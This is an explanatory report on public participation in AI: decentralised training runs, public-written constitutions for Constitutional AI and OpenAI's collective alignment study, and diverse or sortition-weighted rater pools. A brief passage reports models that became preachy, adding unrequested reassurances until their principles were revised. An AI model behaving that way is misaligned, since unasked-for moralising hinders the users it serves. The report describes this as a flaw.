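The evidence for Pluralis-8B is narrower because Avraham and colleagues set out to test the system rather than build a leading model, and their report compares only training loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss ended at 2.41 and stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data centre, which lasted only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm but cannot show how much the compression reduced quality.

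In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion weights over ordinary internet connections in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began retraining the model publicly and promised to release all the weights when it finished. The number of weights does not show how long a model was trained or how good it is, and using ordinary connections does not mean that members of the public took part.

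### The distance to the largest models

By the rule above, Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² operations. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²², probably in part because its machines repeat some calculations to save memory. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 800 times the rule's estimate for Pluralis-8B, and that xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶, 19,000 times that estimate. Covenant-72B took roughly a fortieth as many operations as GPT-4 and a thousandth as many as Grok 4. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026.

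At the pace of the Pluralis-8B run, matching GPT-4's computation would take about 85 years. Finishing in 100 days would require about 310 pools of the same size, with nearly 19,000 contributor machines online at once. Finding that many volunteers would not be the only difficulty. Pluralis admitted at most 60 at a time, and it chose not to add machines to its slowest slice because more copies of that slice would have drifted further apart.

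Avraham and colleagues argue that slow connections would matter less for a larger model, because doubling the width of its layers gives each machine four times as much calculation to do but only twice as much data to send. The argument is sound for network traffic, but larger slices take newcomers longer to download, extra slices add delays, and nobody has tested the system on a much bigger model. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report from the Decentralization Research Center, lists frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing as the two areas that remain concentrated.

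### What the contributors decided

Contributors to both open runs could decide when to join and when to leave. The organisers made the other important decisions:

- **Data.** Pluralis chose FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, chose another web collection and mixed in instructions, code and mathematics near the end.
- **Architecture.** Each company designed its model before the public joined.
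- **Stopping point.** Pluralis planned its learning schedule for 154,900 steps, about one pass through the whole dataset, but ended the run at 60,000.
- **Release.** Covenant AI published the final weights and several earlier versions under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Pluralis published Agora's code, but its report announces no release of the weights.

Neither report mentions a vote on any of this. Covenant AI also fine-tuned its model separately after the shared run, so the peers had no part in post-training. They did influence the schedule indirectly, because the organisers extended training to reach their target amount of text when fewer peers than expected took part. In INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, the organisers also chose who could take part.

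Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran every machine for the first and last slices, and these machines provided about 30% of the pool's theoretical power. It also ran four machines on each of the five middle slices, bringing its total to 44, all housed in a data centre. Contributors supplied about 61 machines at any one time. Over the 40 days, 176 operators contributed 330 machines. Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) nevertheless claims that the run used thousands of graphics processors and took place entirely outside a corporate data centre.

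### Whether contributors own the model

Avraham and colleagues say that Agora makes collectively owned models possible. Each participant holds only one slice of the weights, so nobody can take the model and profit from it alone. The people who trained it could then share in its value, which might pay for future runs. A planned extension would prevent participants from extracting even the weights on their own machines.

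The Pluralis-8B run did not meet this description. Pluralis had machines in every slice and regularly saved the weights to its own cloud storage, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. The report acknowledges that the run depended on specific Pluralis machines and was not decentralised.

Even if the weights were completely divided among contributors, the contributors would not own the model in any useful sense. Owners can normally control how others use their property, receive a share of the income or sell their part, and the report sets out no rules for any of these. Holding a slice also gives a contributor little bargaining power. About 15 machines held each middle slice, so if one contributor objected to the model's use and switched off, the others could carry on. Before the run began, contributors would need an agreement that gave them votes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*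 (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) finds that mainstream AI developers have yet to adopt decentralised governance of this sort.

If Agora did keep the complete weights from everyone, the model would be harder for the public to inspect. Researchers could send it questions through the network, but they could not download it, study its internal workings or check that the network was running the advertised version. A dissatisfied group could not take a copy and train it differently. Secrecy would also stop people from removing the model's safeguards, which is easy with an open-weight model. The network could give trusted inspectors access, but somebody would need the authority to choose them.

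Covenant-72B has the opposite arrangement. Anyone can examine its weights and see how they changed during training, but the peers who paid for the electricity have no more right to the model than anyone else, so their reward has to be something other than control of it.

### Payment and the cost of joining

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards the people and projects working on it with digital tokens called TAO. The validator's scores helped determine which peers earned them. Paying contributors can attract more computing power than goodwill alone, but it also attracts people who care mainly about the payment. Pluralis gave its contributors scores and a public ranking, and its report describes no payment.

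The hardware requirements excluded most people from both runs. Renting one Covenant peer's eight chips would cost $384 a day at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for Olmo 3, and that rate is probably too low for a B200. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run. Agora's requirements were far lower, but contributors still needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit connection and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The delay limit ruled out many people who live far from the company's servers. The median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, many times what a gaming computer has, so a large share of the machines were probably rented or professional servers.

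Of the 612 network addresses that asked to join Agora, 208 got in at least once, typically after waiting about six hours. Almost all requests that were refused were refused because the run was full.

Nobody has shown that these runs are cheaper than training in a data centre. Allen and colleagues say that decentralised projects have mostly demonstrated that such training is possible, and they call for direct comparisons of cost. A fair comparison would have to include idle time. In Agora, the machines holding the middle slices of the model were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, partly because Pluralis kept extra capacity there in case contributors left. Contributors would also need to fund the separate, continuing cost of running the finished model.

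Payment in tokens also left Covenant AI dependent on whoever controlled the network. In April 2026, weeks after the model drew wide attention, the company left Bittensor. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's parts of the network and ended the team's income. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* quotes Dare calling the promise that nobody controls Bittensor "a lie". These are one side's claims. TAO fell by about 15% after the announcement, so any peer still holding tokens lost money. Anyone can still use the published weights, but Covenant AI was no longer on Bittensor to organise the training of a successor.

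## Principles written by the public

Writing a principle requires no special hardware or knowledge of machine learning. Someone who wants a chatbot to admit when it is unsure can say so in one sentence, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, can turn that sentence into training data. In 2023, researchers trained a model on principles from about a thousand Americans. In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers and used the results to revise its rules. In both projects, the organisers decided the final wording.

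### From a sentence to training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. They started with a model that RLHF had taught only to be helpful, so it would help with dangerous requests too. The training then had four stages:

1. Critique. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The software then shows the model a principle, picked at random, and asks what is wrong with the answer. The model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
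2. Revision. The model rewrites its answer and now advises against the idea. It goes through critique and revision four times for each request, with a new random principle each time. Engineers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
3. AI comparison. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. Another model reads both, along with a random principle, and estimates how likely each is to be the better one. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
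4. Reinforcement learning. Engineers train a reward model on these comparisons and use its scores to adjust the language model, as in RLHF.

Human raters still supplied about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, while an AI made 182,831 about harm. A group that writes a constitution for this method therefore replaces only some of the raters' influence, because raters still judge helpfulness.

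A constitution also makes the training goal easier to change, because developers can edit the text instead of collecting new ratings. Some of Bai and colleagues' models became preachy and kept adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. A member of the public could have suggested that edit after reading a few conversations.

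A model has to interpret a principle, however, rather than execute it like computer code. The critiques in these experiments were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revised answer was better. Adding principles made the answers more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues had also picked the 16 principles ad hoc for research, and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

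### Asking a thousand Americans

Anthropic tried this the following year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. They used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They told participants in the instructions that the results would become rules for training a chatbot.

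Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not allow the researchers to balance it by race. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. They were therefore probably more interested in AI than most Americans. The researchers expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but hearing of a product takes much less interest than discussing it in the past month.

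The researchers supplied 21 examples of usable statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Some of the examples conflicted, such as one that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant, although the paper gives an average of 34.

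Moderators kept 275 statements, about a quarter. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements too badly phrased to understand, and they rewrote some instead of deleting them. They also removed requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This was sensible for the experiment, but it meant the training method limited what the public could ask for. A person who cared most about reporting crimes, or about keeping the model's knowledge up to date, had no effect on the result.

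### Group-aware consensus

The researchers could have kept the statements with the most votes in favour, but a large majority would then have decided everything. They used a score called group-aware consensus (GAC) instead. Polis first places each participant on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two. The score for a statement s multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups:

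GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every opinion group g

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with the statement. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%:

| | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall agreement | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
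| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but B has the higher GAC because both groups mostly accept it. Multiplication gives each group a kind of veto, whatever its size, which stops the majority from imposing a principle on the minority. It does not help the minority get its own principle adopted, because the majority has the same veto.

Neither statement would have entered the constitution, because the lowest score among those included was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each to reach that score. If one group had agreed unanimously, the other would still have needed 72%. A "pass" counted against a statement because the formula includes only agreement. With three equally supportive groups, each would have needed about 90% agreement.

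Huang and colleagues set the 0.723 cutoff to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. They feared that a document of a very different length might disrupt the training.

Most statements scored high, with a median GAC of 0.70, and Huang and colleagues saw this as evidence of common ground across political divides. This evidence is weaker than it seems because many of the statements were requests for qualities that few people oppose, such as honesty and kindness. Two people can agree that a chatbot should be fair and still disagree about what a fair answer on gun control would be. The researchers acknowledge that people who agree on a general principle may disagree about how to apply it.

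### Merging and rewording

Three researchers merged similar statements by hand, working separately and then settling their differences. Ten statements on objectivity became four, and three on disability became one. The software draws principles at random during training, so repeated ideas would otherwise have come up more often. Anthropic's constitution was not merged this way, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. Harmlessness therefore kept the extra weight that repetition gave it, while the public's most repeated theme lost some.

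The researchers then turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as little as they could, but the new form is weaker for statements meant as prohibitions, because the training rewarded one answer even if both were bad. For example, participants wrote that an AI should never control humans, and the model learned to prefer whichever answer was "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

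The finished document had more than 50 principles, so each guided less than 2% of the comparisons if the software drew them equally often. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Some principles kept the participants' voice, such as those favouring the response that is "least scary" or has "the least jealousy towards humans".

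### Two models that differed only in their constitutions

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the pretraining text, the human ratings of helpfulness, the number of training steps and the random seeds. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the time, mainly to check that their training had worked.

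| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Training on the public's principles did not measurably reduce the model's knowledge or mathematical ability. The Elo scores, which use a rating system from chess, come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. The small difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance.

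The paper labels the last row inconsistently. Its results table calls the scores "harmfulness", which would make the public model the safer one. The text calls them harmlessness scores, but then concludes that people found Anthropic's model slightly more "helpful", which was a separate test. Harmlessness is almost certainly the right label, because the researchers say they scored the models on "helpfulness" and "harmlessness", with higher scores for the preferred model. The public model therefore did slightly worse. The 22-point gap means that raters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time, a difference the paper describes as only just statistically significant.

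The public model's most favourable result was on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which gives a model too little information to answer a question and tests whether it falls back on a stereotype. The public model was less biased than Anthropic's on all nine dimensions, including age, race and religion. Its improvement was relatively larger on disability, which the public's principle on disability may explain. Part of the overall improvement could also come from a greater readiness to withhold judgment, since the right answer to such questions is often that nobody can tell. The researchers trained only one model per constitution, so it is hard to know how much the gap would change if they repeated the training.

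OpinionQA compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. The public model matched every political group less closely than Anthropic's model did, by two to three percentage points, and both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives. Huang and colleagues think the public model declined to give an opinion more often, because its constitution asked for impartiality. The weaker match isn't necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot to keep out of politics even though they have political opinions themselves.

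The models also differed in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. Two of the researchers, who had read both constitutions, wrote the prompts to bring out such differences, so these examples don't show how common the differences were.

### The researchers' discretion

Huang and colleagues are open about how many decisions they made for the public. Several could have gone another way:

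| Decision | Their choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who the public is | US adults who already followed AI news | Several countries, or one affected community |
| What participants do | Vote on short statements | Judge real answers, or discuss the issues with one another |
| How much to include | 95 ideas, to match Anthropic's constitution | Every statement, weighted by its support |
| Repeated ideas | Manual merging | Extra weight for popular ideas |
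| Conflicting principles | The model decides | People set priorities |
| Requests used in training | The same harmful requests for both models | Requests that suit the public's principles |

A request for help with a crime lets the judge model compare responses on harm, but gives it very little basis for comparing them on accessibility or balance, the subjects on which the two constitutions differed most. Training requests more relevant to those subjects might have produced larger differences between the models.

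### What reached Claude

Anthropic called the work an experiment in a policy memo of December 2023, and it did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's. However, according to the Claude 3 model card, released in March 2024, the company did add one principle from this research, which encourages respect for disability rights. One principle is little to take from 1,127 public statements, but it reached users of a widely used commercial model.

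In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written as a long essay instead of a list. The company said it had consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models. It is unclear whether the 2023 results influenced the text. An essay is harder to link to a public vote, because no single sentence corresponds to a statement that people approved or rejected.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

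OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave. The February 2025 revision drew partly on pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A more detailed study followed that August.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes roughly 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants also scored lists of criteria for a good answer and wrote their own, but they did not review the Model Spec itself.

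Ranking real answers avoids some of the vagueness of abstract principles. Huang and colleagues regretted not showing their participants examples of model behaviour. But OpenAI picked the prompts, so participants could express views only on situations the company had thought of. Unlike the Americans on Polis, they also had no direct way to propose a rule.

To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, researchers built a Model Spec Ranker. They gave the document to GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and asked it to rank the same four answers according to the rules. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

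If OpenAI measured the 80% agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would give 50%. The Ranker had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this influence and adds that another model might interpret the same rules differently.

### Turning rankings into rules

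OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and used the Ranker to test whether agreement rose. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether people's written explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But a researcher cannot read every response once the number of participants grows.

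Neither method let participants approve the proposed rules. This is a significant gap because the same ranking can fit many different rules. A person who prefers the shortest of four answers about vaccines might dislike the tone of the others, distrust their sources or want less to read.

The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. Changes to the most fundamental rules were the least likely to pass. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, lists some of the decisions:

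- Reviewers accepted a clarification on political content. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new one allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", with the same exception, whatever the topic, politician or party.
- They refused to allow more tailored political content, which many participants favoured, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale.
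- They postponed erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported, until more research and product work had been done.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same decisions, although a commercial summary is not ideal evidence. Of these three proposals, OpenAI accepted the one that left its existing policy mostly unchanged.

There is a good argument for the refusal on political targeting. Participants judged one persuasive message at a time and couldn't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million different ones. OpenAI itself notes that participants considered cases in isolation. This is also a weakness in the study's design, because participants never heard the objection and had no chance to change their minds or reject it.

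OpenAI said that the accepted changes would appear in the next release of the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) says that "humanity should be in control" of how people use AI and shape its behaviour, but company reviewers had the final say in the collective alignment study. New wording also helps only if models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79% of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The work seems likely to continue, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

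### Constitutions for open-weight models

A group can change an open-weight model's principles without a company's approval. In the Collective Intelligence Project's Community Models, a community writes and votes on its own principles and applies them to such a model. A patients' association, for instance, could ask for plain language and a clear warning whenever the evidence for a treatment is weak.

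At the hourly price used earlier, computing for the charter stage of the small Apertus 1.5 model would cost about $500, so computing power would not be the main obstacle. The association would still need engineers to prepare the data and someone to pay for running the model. Its model would also pick up tendencies from the base model and from whichever model served as judge. The association's principles would not affect the answers patients got from commercial chatbots.

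### Recording disagreement in the constitution

Even a small community will disagree about some principles. The Polis process dropped statements that divided the two groups, and OpenAI studied only preferences that participants shared. Beltoft and colleagues argue that a constitution should keep a record of such disagreements. They developed their proposal, which they call a living constitution, with a Danish national model in mind, and would give each provision one of three labels:

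- *Settled*: people have discussed the provision and nobody has a substantial objection. Most provisions should be in this category. Human rights and the limits that every system must respect would belong to it from the start.
- *Contested*: people still disagree in good faith after discussion. The document then contains a main version and one or more minority versions, and records who supports each and why.
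- *Underdetermined*: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open. If a model operates in countries with conflicting privacy laws, for example, the document would require it to obey the applicable law without trying to resolve the conflict in advance.

Suppose most participants want a Danish assistant to describe assisted dying neutrally, while several religious communities want it to also mention moral objections. If the first view had 90% support in one opinion group and 20% in the other, its GAC would be 0.18 and the Polis process would discard it. A living constitution could include both views with equal standing.

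Anyone who asked for a provision to be marked as contested would have to show that the disagreement persists after an informed discussion, that it belongs to an identifiable part of the population rather than scattered individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts. These conditions stop people from labelling every difficult question as contested, but they also give considerable power to whoever decides that one side is merely misinformed. People with no organisation behind them might find it hard to show that they are an identifiable group, although voting data from a tool like Polis could help.

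The committee that writes the main version would also write the minority ones. Beltoft and colleagues worry that a separate body would draft the minority text less well, leaving a group represented in the document but with a weaker case. They compare the minority versions to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. The committee would review contested provisions at regular intervals. If the same group always ended up in the minority, people could see this in the record, and it might be a sign that somebody had captured the process.

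Beltoft and colleagues also set out five requirements for the document as a whole. People should be able to revise it through a defined process, without silent edits. It should have separate sections, so that changing one does not disturb the rest. Each statement should have a traceable source, and the document should make clear who wrote it and for whom. Representatives of everyone affected should have a real part in developing it. The researchers compared Claude's constitution with this list and found that it covered some critical points insufficiently.

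Under the proposal, somebody has to choose the first participants and decide how the committee votes before any legitimate process exists for making those choices. Beltoft and colleagues accept this and ask the designers to be honest about their mandate.

It is also uncertain how a model would learn from a contested provision. The researchers suggest that it could present the range of views, follow the main version unless a particular service selects a minority one, or refer the question to a person. Ordinary Constitutional AI does none of these. It draws one principle at a time, so it might reward an answer under the main version and penalise a similar answer under the minority version. The reward model would probably learn a compromise that neither side asked for. Engineers would need training examples that show when each version applies, and nobody has yet tested this by training a model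 on a living constitution.

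## Ratings from the public: who takes part and how the model learns from them

Rating an answer is easier than writing a principle, because raters usually don't have to explain their choice. Developers have collected ratings from paid raters, from groups that resemble a country's population and from ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. The ratings depend on both who the raters are and which answers they can choose from.

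### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, use this request to contrast a reply that draws on the person's faith with a secular one. A rater who prefers the religious reply adds one comparison to a dataset. Engineers then fit a reward model to all the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

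P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The reward model supplies the scores, and e is about 2.718. If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

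For each comparison, the software calculates a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. A choice that the model had rated 73% likely gives a penalty of 0.31. One it had rated 27% likely gives a penalty of 1.31 and shifts the scores almost three times as much. Ratings that contradict the model's current prediction therefore have more influence than ratings that confirm it.

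If 73 of 100 raters prefer the religious reply, the best-fitting difference between the two replies' scores is about 1. The difference would be the same whether the other 27 objected strongly or barely cared, which is one way that averaging hides a minority's views.

In the last step, engineers train the language model to produce answers that get high scores, with a penalty of strength β that keeps it close to its starting point. In theory, this training multiplies the relative odds of two answers by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a 1-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this, but it can still turn a preference held by 73% of raters into the reply that nearly everyone receives. Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula, with scores calculated from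 the language model's own probabilities.

### Raters from more countries

Early rater pools were small. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, all in English. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In late 2023, each participant completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held about six conversations on subjects of their choice. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, they were given no rules about what made an answer good. Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes of work, roughly £16,000 in total.

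Different groups of raters ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, and a small model from the French company Mistral was seven places higher among Africans. Some of this may be chance, because even random groups of 100 produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. The smaller the group, the more likely it was to pick a model that the wider population liked less. Groups of 100 men generally chose worse for the whole US sample than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better for the whole sample but worse for non-white participants. Even the best model for the US sample would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three other models chosen at random.

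PRISM's participants were more diverse than those of earlier datasets, but still far from globally representative. All of them had to speak English, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 65% were white and over 40% came from Britain or the United States. Kirk and colleagues themselves call this kind of participation "thin" because raters do not usually share in the profits from the models they improve.

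A more varied pool of raters also needs varied answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. People disagreed widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of participants' preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one that expressed traditional values. Someone who would prefer a religious reply to a request about grief might therefore never see one, however many raters took part.

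To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then tested whether models could learn a particular set of values from such answers, with an AI judge choosing among them. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers expressed the chosen values little more than before, but those fine-tuned on the varied answers beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

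Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full group is not representative of the five countries' populations.

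In both projects, people gave their ratings individually. For STELA (2024), Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead held group discussions about language models' answers with people from four historically underrepresented communities in the United States. They concluded that discussion can bring out values people had not put into words, along with the circumstances behind them. A reward model trained only on people's choices does not learn those values or circumstances. But discussions take much more time per participant, and somebody has to turn what people said into training data.

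### Choosing raters by lottery

Researchers can also correct a skewed pool of raters after collecting the ratings. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied a lottery procedure from citizens' assemblies to the 1,394 PRISM participants who had provided usable comparisons.

The panel was meant to resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel could be up to a tenth above or below its share of the population, so a group making up 20% of adults needed 18% to 22% of the seats. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels could meet them, so a procedure called LEXIMIN gives each possible panel a probability of being chosen. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.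 Two people with the same demographic profile get the same chance.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways:

- **Hard panel.** They drew one panel and trained only on its members' ratings.
- **Soft panel.** They kept all the ratings but weighted each person by their chance of selection, π. Someone with a 50% chance counted five times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

Both the hard-panel and soft-panel versions first average each person's comparisons, so people who rated more don't gain influence. If the researchers drew a very large number of hard panels, each person would appear in a fraction π of them, and the average of their training objectives would equal the soft panel's.

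Sana and colleagues trained Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, using direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained others on all the PRISM ratings without weights and on PRISM's own representative US sample. They then tested the models against the constitution that Huang and colleagues had gathered from the American public, which they divided into 75 clauses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions per clause and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings. The results for the largest model were:

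| Ratings used in training | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average number of rivals beaten, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All PRISM ratings, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard-panel model beat the model trained on all ratings 61.8% of the time. Their Bradley–Terry scores differed by 0.45, which implies almost the same win rate. The soft-panel model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the gaps between them grew with size.

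The larger effect is hard to attribute to the quotas. The hard and soft panels aim at the same population, so better representation cannot explain why one did so much better than the other. Every model received the same number of training updates, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the hard panel's much smaller one. The order held when the researchers retrained the hard-panel and US-sample models for fewer steps, but the hard-panel model still went through its data more than 12 times. The published scores do not include a random group of 145 raters, which would have been a useful control. The hard panel may also have done better because of which raters happened to be drawn.

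Dataset size does not differ between the soft panel and all ratings, so the soft panel's 2-point advantage over an even split is probably the better measure of the effect of representation. Some of that advantage may also come from giving each rater equal influence, which the unweighted training did not do.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US studies. A retired woman in Manchester could therefore fill an American quota, even though her views on healthcare or guns might be very different from those of a retired woman in Ohio. Sana and colleagues warn that "demographic representativeness is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy". They write that quotas are an imperfect substitute for values and may miss important viewpoints that do not follow demographic lines. The panel members had rated answers in 2023 for another study. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly,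 they never met, heard evidence or voted on how developers should use their ratings.

### Finding people who are hard to reach

A lottery can only choose from people who have already joined the pool. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes several problems the teams had with recruitment:

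- **Internet access.** Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people on the wrong side of the digital divide, because the recruitment platforms did not cover them.
- **Attitudes.** Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and optimists tended to be more supportive of how models behave. Online ratings may therefore make a model look more acceptable than it is.
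- **Language and tools.** A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussions online and in person. Speech-recognition software struggled with Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, so transcribing what people had said was difficult.
- **Pay.** The Ubuntu-AI team built a platform that pays African creative workers for contributing information about their designs and backgrounds. Payment makes participation possible for people who could not afford to volunteer.

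Agarwal and colleagues met the same shortage in 2026, when they wanted people in five countries to judge their models but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They built their dataset without live raters, from surveys in which interviewers questioned representative samples in 92 countries, usually face to face. Language models turned the answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 invented requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In blind tests, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged models trained on this data to be more typical of their country's values.

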